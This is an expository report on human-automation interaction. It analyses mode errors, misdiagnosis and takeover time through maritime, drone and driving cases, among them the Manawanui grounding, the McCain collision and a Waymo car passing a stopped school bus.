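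A design can pass the test and still mislead people. The method can find ambiguity in a display, but it assumes that users notice everything shown, so it cannot predict inattention. The receiver's own screen showed "DR" whenever it applied, so an officer who relied on that screen would have had an accurate model, but these officers looked at it for more than a day without noticing the letters. The results also depend on the user's model that the analyst puts in. The manual described the receiver's two modes, so an analyst who took the model from the manual would have missed the rule that the officers actually used.

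The number of mode combinations is another difficulty, mainly for people working by hand. Ten subsystems with two modes each have 1,024 combinations, even without the user's model. A computer can search that many easily, but someone still has to describe every transition correctly, including those the designers did not expect.

### HMNZS Manawanui, 2024

The Royal Majesty's receiver changed mode by itself, but the crew of the New Zealand naval ship Manawanui lost track of a mode change they had made themselves. On 5 October 2024, the ship was surveying the sea floor close to a reef on the south coast of Upolu, in Samoa, with 75 people on board. It steered with two azimuth thrusters, propellers that can swivel to push in any direction. When the ship was "in hand", the thrusters followed levers on the bridge. In autopilot, the system turned the thrusters to hold a set heading, and moving the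 levers did not steer the ship.

The survey required the ship to run back and forth in lines, turning at the end of each. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed what happened from the voyage data recorder, which stored thruster movements and voices on the bridge.

| Time | On the bridge | Thrusters and ship |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef | In hand, and both thrusters respond |
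| 18:13:08 | The ship goes back into autopilot | The autopilot holds 340 |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch orders a turn to starboard with the levers | The thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:57 | He reports "no steering to starboard", having raised the power to about 75% | Still heading 340 |
| 18:16:43 | He orders both thrusters astern at 80% power | Their angles do not match the order |
| 18:17:00 | He orders full power astern | Both thrusters push ahead at full power |
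| 18:17:59 | The captain tells him to turn instead of going astern | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:18:23 | He reports that he has shut down the engines | Thrust falls to zero |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot | The thrusters respond again |

The officer's first error was to use the levers without leaving autopilot. The rule he followed, to move the levers to turn, was correct for a ship under hand control. According to the Court, control had switched between autopilot and hand four times in the nine minutes before 18:13:08. Only 99 seconds passed between the last switch and the failed turn. After so many changes, it would be easy to remember the ship as being under hand control, because it recently had been. This was probably a lapse, and it produced a mode error.

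The thrusters were not responding correctly to the levers, and the officer's second error was to conclude that thruster control had failed. He tried increasingly forceful remedies. The power he ordered did reach the thrusters, but the autopilot kept them pointing ahead, so the ship sped up from about 6 knots towards the reef while he believed he was applying full power to stop it.

There was evidence against a failure. Both thrusters had stopped following the levers at the same moment, which suggests a shared cause. The ship held its heading of 340 degrees in a wind of 20 to 25 knots, which suggests that something was still steering it, because a ship that has lost its steering will usually wander. An alarm on the electronic chart began to sound about half a minute after the failed turn, but nobody on the recording commented on it. With several quiet minutes, the officer might have put these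 facts together, but the ship reached the reef just over three minutes after the first failed order.

A conversation on the bridge may have made a breakdown seem more likely, because people more easily recognise a kind of problem they have just been thinking about. At 18:13:36, just over a minute before the failed turn, the officer and his supervisor were discussing machinery breakdown drills and getting the anchors ready. The Court did not say that this affected the diagnosis, and one recording cannot prove that it did.

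The procedure for a thruster control failure would have restored steering even though that diagnosis was wrong, because the first step on the ship's bridge card was to switch from autopilot to hand control. Taking the thrust off came only after that. A procedure that starts by ruling out the simplest cause can protect people from their own misjudgements, but only if they use it. The Court found that the officer had not completed the required thruster training, and that the supervisor and the captain did not hold the navy's endorsement for that ship.

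The captain reached the bridge 39 seconds before the ship struck, and the officer told her that he had full power astern and the ship was not stopping. She had little chance to question this. Like the master of the Royal Majesty, she was given an officer's conclusion as if it were an observation. After the grounding, the crew tried the backup controls, which did not respond either. This was another sign that the levers were not the problem, but almost ten minutes passed before somebody asked about taking the ship out of "auto". A voice on the recording then said, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

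The crew could not get the ship off the reef and abandoned it that evening. It caught fire, capsized and sank. The Court found no evidence of a power loss or steering failure.

Degani and Heymann's test might not have found this problem. The officer seems to have known that the ship had two modes and what each did, so his model of the system could have matched the machine's diagram exactly, but he had lost track of which mode the ship was in. To represent that error, an analyst would have to add an event in which the user forgets a change of mode. Almost any system with more than one mode would then fail the test, so it would be more useful to ask how quickly the user would discover the error from the system's behaviour or displays.

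### The school bus in Austin, 2026

A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026 after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The agent was wrong about the scene, not the automation's mode, and the software then followed a rule that would have been sound if the answer had been right.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus picking up children at about 7:55 a.m. on a Texas road with no central divider. The bus's red lights were strobing and both stop arms were extended, so state law required drivers in both directions to stop. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms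 were still out. There was no crash.

Human drivers were also breaking the law. Three cars passed the bus on its own side of the road after the Waymo car had stopped, a fourth passed on the Waymo car's side before the agent replied, and another followed the Waymo car past the bus. If the agent could see this traffic, it may have misled them, because moving traffic usually means that a road is open. The lights, the stop arms and the children getting on were evidence that this one was not. The NTSB has not said which of these the agent could see.

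The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings, because the NTSB has published only preliminary facts and has not determined a probable cause. "Human error" could also cover different kinds of events. The agent may have seen the bus clearly but misjudged it, meant to answer "Yes" but pressed the wrong button, or had a picture that did not show the signals.

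The best evidence of what the agent saw would be the video as it appeared on the agent's screen, because the recording stored in the car may be sharper. A strobing light is dark part of the time, so a still frame or a jerky video could miss it. A passing car could also have hidden the stop arms for a moment. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo and the school district have been running tests with buses to understand the lighting patterns better, which suggests that they are at least considering visibility. The link's delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter with a stationary bus.

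Investigators could also show the same video and question to other trained agents, without telling them what happened. If many also answered "No", the picture or the wording would largely explain the error. If nearly all answered "Yes", the error would more likely be this agent's own misjudgement or slip.

To tell a slip from a mistake, investigators need to know what the agent intended. An agent who had slipped might have tried to change the answer at once, or might say afterwards that the bus was obviously loading. One who had misjudged the scene would have had no reason to correct the answer and could probably explain it. For example, the agent might have taken the lights for ordinary hazard lights, or assumed that a bus with traffic flowing past it was not loading. The agent's earlier answers could also help. Occasional wrong answers to very easy questions would point to slips, while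 repeated errors about buses seen from the front would point to a faulty rule. The layout of the answer buttons and the reply time are also relevant, though a fast answer could come from either a slip or a confident mistake.

### The software's own misapplied rule

Waymo's cars had already broken the school-bus law without an agent's help, because of a software error that resembled a person's rule-based mistake. Waymo described the error in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what others will do, some that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they might be obstructing it and drove on to clear its way. Not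 blocking a bus is a good rule in ordinary traffic, but staying stopped while children are boarding should have taken priority.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. It updated all the affected cars by 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. The January case therefore happened after the fix, and it had a different immediate cause, because the car had stopped and sent a request for help before it moved.

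On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the 2025 software update adequately fixed the problem and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total is not public and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. If some of the later incidents involved agents' answers, changing the driving software alone would not prevent them.

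In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB to need 12 to 24 months to investigate the Austin case, which would put its final report in 2027 or early 2028. He also pointed out that most of the incident reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. In a city without them, an agent's wrong answer might leave no public trace, so the number of known cases is a poor measure of how often agents are wrong.

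### Yes-or-no prompts

Whatever the agent saw, the form of the question made an error more dangerous. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. The correct answer is "No" if the vehicle is not a school bus, and also if it is one with its signals off. An agent who could not see any signals might answer "No" as well. The software receives the same answer in all these cases, although the car should wait in some of them. On the Royal Majesty, the ambiguity ran the other way, from machine to human, because the console had one display for two states of the machine.

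A closed question also directs attention to a single hypothesis. An agent might reply that children are getting on a bus when asked what is happening ahead. If the question is about active signals, the same agent may look only for lights and has no way to mention the children. The person who wrote the prompt has already decided which evidence counts, and the agent may not notice that something important is missing.

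The software also can't detect a mistake from the answer alone, because a single wrong press turns "Yes" into "No" and both are valid replies. If the agent had to answer separately what kind of vehicle it was and whether its stop arms were out, some errors would produce contradictory answers, and the car could stay where it was and send the questions again. Requiring the agent to mark the stop arm on the picture, or to confirm that the arm is folded, would make careless answers harder to give.

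Agents may also come to expect the answer "No" if most of the buses they are asked about are parked or waiting at a light, just as people miss more hazards when hazards are rare. If, hypothetically, 95 of every 100 buses had no active signals, an agent who always answered "No" would be right 95% of the time but would wrongly release the car whenever a bus did have active signals. Waymo has not published how often agents get this question or what the answers are.

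Yes-or-no prompts are quick to read and answer, which is useful because a car waiting in a traffic lane can create a hazard. Most questions probably concern matters where a mistake would do little harm. But a wrong "No" about a school bus sends a car past children who may be about to cross the road, which is far worse than holding up some traffic for a minute with a wrong "Yes". A designer could therefore require more evidence for the answer that lets the car move, such as agreement from a second agent.

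Two agents would tend to make the same mistake if both saw the same dark frame or read the same ambiguous question, so adding a second agent would help less than if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two agents who were each wrong once in 1,000 answers would both be wrong only once in a million. The car's own sensors could provide a more independent check. Remote-assistance companies argue that a vehicle will reject unsafe advice, but this car moved off after one word from the agent, even though it had enough evidence of a school bus to stop and query the agent about it.

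## Failures to diagnose an unfamiliar situation

The officer steering the Manawanui had a procedure for the fault he believed he was facing. Other operators have no procedure, or have already tried the ones that seemed to fit, and must work out what is happening from an incomplete mental model while the ship or car keeps moving. Designers choose instruments and alarms with particular faults in mind, so the display might not show a fault they did not foresee.

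Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear reactors, chemical plants and laboratories that handled radioactive material. He judged that in nearly all of them the operators could have chosen and carried out a suitable action if they had known the plant's state. As at Three Mile Island ten years later, the hard part was identifying the problem. Only about five of the accidents arose from routine operation, and an accidental movement of a control was important in only three. Rasmussen acknowledged that the sample was small and that he had classified the cases by his own judgement. Accident reports also leave out the faults that operators diagnosed correctly, so his review cannot show how often they succeed.

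### How a diagnosis goes wrong

People often settle on the first plausible explanation and stay with it, which psychologists call fixation. Rasmussen illustrated this with the French astronomer Lalande, who was mapping the sky in 1795 when he found that a star had moved between two nights. Because stars do not move like that, he crossed out the first observation and put a question mark beside the second. He had seen the planet Neptune, half a century before anyone recognised it. A mistake was much more likely than a new planet, but he could have checked by measuring again. Rasmussen found that the operators in his accident reports similarly tended to distrust readings that indicated a rare but dangerous state.

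Operators may also test too little, or run tests whose results fit more than one explanation. Rasmussen recorded technicians thinking aloud as they looked for faults in electronic instruments. In some of the 30 cases, features on the instrument's screen pointed closely to the fault. The technicians sometimes mentioned these features, but used them only to decide which part of the instrument to open. They then worked through their usual sequence of checks. This habit was hard to break because the checks normally found the fault.

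On a ship, the same persistence can use up the time available. When the cargo ship BBC Africa was leaving a channel in August 2023, its crew transferred the steering from one side of the bridge to the central console. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the rudder then swung hard to port, against the pilot's orders. *Delayed Emergency Response Contributed to Collision and $1M in Damage*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that the chief officer saw that a console indicator light had gone out and pressed the button several times to re-engage the controls. He tested only one explanation, that the console had not registered the command. After about a minute, the master used the emergency override and regained control of the rudder, but it was too late to avoid hitting a moored ship.

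Operators also often overlook the side effects of a remedy. For example, an officer who stops the propeller to avoid a collision may forget that this makes the rudder less effective. Under pressure, people are likely to concentrate on the problem they are trying to fix.

Automation can also supply a diagnosis, which the operator may accept without checking. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes an American warship taking on supplies from another ship close alongside. The displays that repeat the gyrocompass heading behaved abnormally, and the helmsman applied up to 20 degrees of left rudder to counter an apparent turn to starboard. The warship's stern swung rapidly towards the other ship. The helmsman and the officer supervising him noticed that the compass readings disagreed, but thought the steering might have failed, and the captain announced a loss of steering.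 The steering was working, and the helmsman had been using it to correct for a false reading.

Distrusting the instruments as a rule would not have been safe either, as Lalande's mistake shows. The helmsman needed an independent source of information, such as the view of the ship alongside.

### The John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when its helmsman reported a loss of steering. The ships collided a little over three minutes later, killing ten of the destroyer's sailors and injuring 48. The NTSB's findings, reproduced in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, state that someone had unintentionally moved steering control to the next console and that the steering system had not malfunctioned.

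The destroyer had two touch-screen stations side by side on the bridge, the helm and the lee helm, and a backup steering station near the stern. The helmsman was controlling both the rudder and the speed. The captain saw that he was struggling and ordered the lee helm to take over the speed, which required the crew to transfer the throttle for each of the two propellers separately. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, gives the ship's course during the next few minutes.

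| Time | Change of control | Course in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:20 | The port throttle moves from the helm to the lee helm | 230 |
| 05:20:39 | The steering also moves to the lee helm, and nobody notices | About 228 |
| Soon afterwards | The starboard throttle moves to the lee helm, but the two throttles are no longer linked | Turning left |
| About 05:22 | The lee helmsman slows only the port propeller | 216 |
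| 05:23:01 | The stern station takes the steering | 194 |
| 05:23:27 | The stern station takes it again, after the helm briefly took it back | About 183 |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collide | About 177 |

The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current. When he lost control, the rudder moved to the centre and the ship began to drift left. The captain ordered a lower speed, but Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* reports that the port propeller slowed to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard one stayed at 87. The uneven thrust pushed the ship further left. In the last minute, the rudder briefly swung hard to port as control moved between the bridge and the stern.

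The crew believed, with reason, that the steering had failed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the ship's control system had issued 63 alerts that August, or about three a day, most of them about steering. Most were false alarms, but they made a steering fault the first explanation anyone would think of. The helmsman turned the wheel slightly each way without effect and called out "loss of steering", as his training required. He knew only that his own wheel was not working, but the phrase implied that the whole system had failed, and everyone who heard it began to deal with that problem.

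The captain remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudder centred while the ship swung left, and his second-in-command remembered wondering, "Why are we turning?" The turn was getting faster, which the speeds of the two propellers could explain but a centred rudder could not. Both men were concentrating on the steering. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found that nobody on the bridge had checked whether the steering had really failed. The crew could have checked by reading the name of the controlling station on either screen.

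That name was in a small box, in green text only a little larger than ordinary print. The system's normal mode also had a safeguard that required sailors at both stations to press a button before steering control moved between them. But about 45 minutes earlier, after another false alarm, the captain had switched to a backup mode because he trusted it more in crowded water. In that mode, any station could take control without asking, so that sailors elsewhere could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain had good reason to distrust the automation, but he did not know that switching modes removed the safeguard.

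A large red button on the bridge would have returned the steering to the helm at once. The NTSB concluded that pressing it when the trouble began would probably have prevented the collision. Many of the crew thought it sent control to the stern. When the officers eventually decided to steer from there, a sailor at the stern correctly pressed the button at his own station. A sailor on the bridge, trying to help, then pressed the button there and took control away from the stern.

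The crew's knowledge of the throttles had similar gaps. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that linked them, but the ship's logs indicate that they were still unlinked. According to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, the Navy's manual did not mention that box or fully explain how to divide steering and speed between two stations in backup mode. The chief petty officer who trained the crew had received at most an hour of instruction. The lee helmsman had come from a ship with different controls, and the helmsman had steered the McCain alone only six times before that watch.

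The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB also found that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy told Miller and colleagues that the system did not play a major role. That is hard to accept, because the same design hid which station controlled the steering and the fact that the throttles were separated. Fatigue probably contributed too, because the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept that night.

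Nobody knows exactly how steering control moved. Three sailors at the consoles denied touching anything that could have moved it, and investigators ruled out a malfunction because the system's logs showed none. Whatever the cause, the crew had more than three minutes to find where control had gone. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* says they became so "hyper-focused" on their own ship during that time that they lost track of the ships around them. They did not warn nearby ships by radio, although the captain's standing orders required it.

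### The Watchkeeper accident, 2018

A remote crew has even less information. On 13 June 2018, a team at West Wales Airport was landing a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone, in a gusting crosswind. When the aircraft touched the runway, its automatic landing system did not register contact with the ground, so it abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The aircraft had also drifted off the runway. The crew saw grass on their video screen, believed the aircraft had landed on it and cut the engine. The aircraft was about 40 feet up, and it glided across a road into a tree.

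Researchers at the University of Southampton analysed the accident with the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976. In this model, people's expectations from experience direct what they look for and do, and what they then see confirms or changes those expectations. With help from four specialists in uncrewed systems, the researchers coded the official investigation's account into expectations, information and actions. They then built a second sequence to show what should have happened.

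The two sequences differ mainly in where the pilots were looking. In the actual sequence, air traffic control reported that the aircraft had touched down, which usually meant that it had landed. Aircraft had drifted at that airport before, so the drift seemed normal. The camera then showed grass that appeared to be stationary. In the correct sequence, the pilots would have watched the status display, waited for it to show "ground contact", and seen a message that the system had aborted the landing. The climb rate and altitude on the same display would have confirmed this. But the message was not prominent, and the video was more compelling.

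The video was also a poor source of information. Following standard practice, the crew had turned the camera backwards to protect its lens, and one pilot had already confused left with right while watching the video. Its designers had intended the camera for surveillance, not for judging landings.

The crew's experience made matters worse. They knew from earlier trials that a Watchkeeper slows down much faster on grass than on a runway, so they thought they had to cut the engine quickly. Four seconds after the aircraft had aborted by itself, a pilot ordered it to abort, and two seconds later he or she cut the engine, which is disastrous if the aircraft is in the air. If, say, wrongly cutting the engine does 20 times as much harm as leaving it on for a few more seconds on the grass, a pilot should cut it only when the odds that the aircraft has landed are better than 20 to 1, or about 95%.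 The crew may well have felt that certain, but nobody had checked the altitude.

Much of this could happen in a remote operation centre for ships, where staff also depend on cameras with a limited view and may miss a change of mode on another screen while watching a vivid picture. In a 2015 study of a control display for uncrewed vessels, Osga and McWilliams found that the view from a rear camera could distract operators from other visual tasks.

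Ships are slower than aircraft and move in two dimensions, so their operators will usually be under less time pressure and have more than six seconds. But a heavy ship responds slowly, and an operator who takes a minute to discover a mistake may have no room left to correct it.

The analysis is limited even for aircraft, because it covers one accident and because the researchers and their specialists knew how it ended when they decided what the pilots should have been watching. Their comparison identifies the message the crew missed, but it cannot show that a larger message or a sound would have changed the pilots' minds in six seconds.

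### What drivers know about cruise control

Researchers can study the effect of an operator's mental model more directly in cars, because they can give drivers different information and then make the automation fail. Most of this work concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front while the driver steers.

In one of these experiments, 78 experienced drivers used the system in a large simulator at the University of Iowa. Drivers with a strong understanding of the system responded earlier when it failed to detect an object ahead, according to *Understanding Adaptive Cruise Control*. *Advanced vehicle technology* adds that drivers with more accurate models looked at the road more often early in the drive, while the system was still working. This may partly explain their earlier responses, since drivers who already knew where a failure was likely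 and were watching for it would not need to diagnose it quickly.

The difference in understanding took little training. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* concludes that a modest amount of information about what the system does and where it fails was enough to produce large differences between the groups. However, the researchers had also asked about drivers' earlier experience with cruise control, and people who know a system well may be more careful drivers in other ways.

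Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' mental models of the system influenced their reactions to a failure, but their trust in it did not. After the failure, their mental models became more accurate, while their trust stayed the same. Drivers can therefore learn about a system's limits by encountering them, though this is much safer in a simulator than on a motorway.

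Researchers have also tested incorrect descriptions, but mostly for their effect on attitudes. In the dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, 51 people drove with the same simulated system three times over six weeks. One group had read a correct description, another an idealised one that omitted possible problems, and a third one that included problems that never occurred. Beggiato and Krems, who published the results in 2013, found that experience brought the groups' mental models closer to the real system. Trust kept falling among those who had read the idealised description. The experiment did not measure how the drivers responded to a dangerous failure, so it cannot show whether an idealised description makes a crash more likely.

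### System knowledge and drilled procedures

These results seem to favour teaching operators how their systems work. Many trainers would rather drill them in procedures, because a frightened or tired person can follow a practised sequence more reliably than they can reason through a problem. Laboratory experiments support this view more than one might expect.

In 1977, Andrew Shepherd and colleagues taught people to diagnose faults in a chemical plant from a picture of its control panel. Those who learned general rules for narrowing down a fault diagnosed new faults better than those who learned the theory of the plant. In 1985, Nancy Morris and William Rouse gave people different combinations of operating guidelines and principles for running a simulated plant. Neither kind of instruction improved the diagnosis of unfamiliar failures, but people given guidelines kept the plant steadier.

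David Kieras and Susan Bovair obtained a different result in 1984 with a simple control panel. People who had learned how its parts were connected mastered the procedures faster, remembered them better and worked out shortcuts. Further experiments showed that specific information was useful, such as which switch sent power to which component, but general principles helped little. This may reconcile the findings, since "theory" can mean either the physics of a plant or the effect of pressing a button. However, all three studies tested beginners on artificial tasks in which no lives were at risk.

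The McCain's crew lacked specific knowledge about the red button. One correct sentence explaining it would probably have helped them, while knowing the hydraulics of the rudder would not have. A drill could not have replaced that explanation, because the sailor who pressed the wrong button was trying to carry out the emergency procedure.

Drills also cannot cover every situation. The Watchkeeper simulator could reproduce about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft had 760 possible failures and alerts. Even if instructors covered all 760 individually, more than 288,000 possible pairs would remain. The crew faced a combination that their simulator could not reproduce, in which the landing timed out and video showed the aircraft leaving the runway.

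People may also abandon a procedure if they do not know its purpose. In about a third of the accidents Rasmussen studied, someone had not followed a prescribed procedure. Many of these procedures guarded against rare dangers that the operator could not easily see, and they were inconvenient the rest of the time. Operators therefore changed them to make them more convenient, which removed the margin of safety. Rasmussen preferred to give operators better information rather than enforce procedures more strictly.

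The most useful drills are safe under several explanations of what is happening. The warship that was taking on supplies carried out an emergency breakaway, which separates the two ships and was a good response whether the fault was in the steering or the compass. Cutting the Watchkeeper's engine, however, was safe under only one explanation. An operator who first takes an action that is safe under several explanations gains time to diagnose the problem.

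When a driver doesn't understand a situation, braking is often a safe response, though not with a lorry close behind. Slowing down is usually safe for a ship, and it was a reasonable order on the McCain, but it made the turn worse because nobody knew that the throttles had separated. Even this simple response depended on knowing what the controls were connected to.

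## Taking over in time, from one vehicle or several

The McCain's crew had enough time to recover the steering but did not understand what had happened to it. Other operators know the right response but begin it too late for the vehicle to obey. A takeover, the passage of control from the automation to a person, therefore has a time budget. It succeeds only if:

time available > noticing + waiting for an operator + regaining awareness + deciding + acting + link delay + vehicle response

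The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the moment of harm. A remote operator may be busy with another vehicle, which adds a wait, and the picture and the command take time to travel, which adds a link delay. A driver at the wheel has neither delay. Vehicle response is the time a car needs to brake or a ship needs to turn. Some of these steps overlap, since a driver can brake while still working out what is ahead, so adding them up gives a cautious estimate of the time needed.

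### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of takeover come from driving simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the car's request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 average times for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

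Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers had to take over. They took 2.25 seconds on average in the most urgent conditions and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. Drivers partly choose their takeover time, so a quick response to a short warning does not prove that the warning was long enough.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

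| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds longer |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds shorter |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
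| The second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice suggests that the overall average takeover time may be too low for ordinary driving, since participants may take over several times in one session, while the owner of a reliable car may not do so for months. Participants also know that something is likely to happen. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car.

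Designers also have to allow for the slowest drivers, whose times an average doesn't show. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that some individuals may have taken much longer than the group means, and that collisions involve the outliers.

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph towards a stopped lorry. If it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 70 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 2.2 seconds. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds therefore needs about 5 seconds' warning. Suppose also that drivers' takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long tail typical of reaction times, with a standard deviation of half the mean. With 7 seconds' warning, about 8% of drivers would brake too late to stop before the lorry, compared with fewer than 1% with 10 seconds' warning.

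These percentages are illustrative, but they fit two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe. Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than 7 seconds too little time for a fully distracted driver to take over, and Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds was adequate.

### Why a hand on the wheel is not awareness

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first control movement, whether or not the driver understands what is happening. Grasping the wheel is a practised action that an alarm alone can trigger. To steer around a lorry, the driver also has to see whether the next lane is free and judge what the car behind is about to do. The Uber operator in Tempe turned the wheel about a second after she looked up, which would count as an excellent takeover time in a simulator study.

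Drivers seem to regain awareness much more slowly than they return their hands to the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues found in 2024 that drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control. Both periods are several times the average takeover time, though neither measures awareness itself.

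A faster takeover can be worse. Radlmayr and Bengler's review associated longer time budgets with slower but better takeovers, presumably because drivers used the extra seconds to look around. Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time. A 10-second warning may be long enough for nearly everyone to brake but too short for many drivers to change lanes safely.

### Takeover at sea

People usually have more time to take over a ship than a road vehicle, but they also need more. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues estimated how much more by surveying 47 master mariners. They reasoned that an ordinary ship already runs automatically from its master's point of view, because a junior officer handles it until something goes wrong. The officer then calls the master, who arrives knowing little about the problem and has to take charge.

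The masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. For the most stressful call they could remember, they reported taking 3.1 minutes on average, with 8.1 available. They took about as long to respond to their most recent call, although it was less pressing and they had 10.3 minutes available. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge whatever the reason and judge the urgency when they get there.

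Some masters gave much longer times than average. Nine said they would need 5 minutes in an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles, and the longest estimate was 10 minutes. More experienced masters did not give shorter times. The masters gave all these figures from memory, and only 37 of the 47 answered every question, so the figures are a rough guide.

An operator ashore does not have to walk to the bridge, but if the ship is uncrewed, there is no officer to explain the problem. In the 37 most stressful cases, masters rated the officer's handover as effective 27 times, and the bridge's alarms and messages only 18 times. Takeover is slow even at a console. Shyshova and colleagues' experiments on automated inland vessels, summarised in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), suggest allowing more than 20 seconds even in simplified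 situations.

A ship can take longer to respond than its operator. The IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship to travel forward up to 4.5 times its length before it has turned 90 degrees. For a 200-metre ship, that is 900 metres, or about 1.8 minutes at 16 knots. An emergency stop may take 15 lengths, or 3 kilometres. The following table assumes a fixed obstacle straight ahead, hard braking for the car and a turn for the ship.

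| Part of the budget | Car at 70 mph, driver at the wheel | Ship at 16 knots, master called to the bridge | Same ship, operator ashore and free |
|---|---|---|---|
| From noticing to first action | 2.7 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 20 seconds or more |
| Link delay | None | None | 1 second (assumed) |
| Vehicle response | 2.2 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Total | About 5 seconds | About 5 minutes | A little over 2 minutes |

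The operator ashore appears to do best, but the 20 seconds come from simplified tests, and the column assumes that nobody else needs the operator. If the alarm sounds just as the operator starts a five-minute task on another ship, the total exceeds 7 minutes. That would use up nearly all of the 8.1 minutes that masters remembered having in their most stressful emergencies.

### The Veitch experiment

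The most direct test of these pressures at sea comes from the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). For *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues asked 32 people to supervise simulated autonomous ferries from a control centre on land. Each person had to intervene twice, first when the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and then when they had to detect the event themselves and take over without being asked.

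The researchers varied five factors and assigned people to the conditions at random. They recorded how well each person handled the event and how quickly they reacted.

| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Experienced navigators or video game players | Both had useful skills, and neither group excelled over the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
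| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

The 20-second condition was severe, since taking over an inland vessel may take longer than that. According to Christensen and colleagues, the lack of decision support made the effect of time pressure worse. A system that proposes a response may shorten the time the operator needs to decide, but the operator then needs time to check the proposal.

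The small effect of monitoring time is only partly reassuring. Mackworth's volunteers were already missing more signals after half an hour, though they had less to look at on his clock than people have in a ferry simulator. Real shifts last for hours, and most pass without an emergency, whereas participants in an experiment have reason to expect one.

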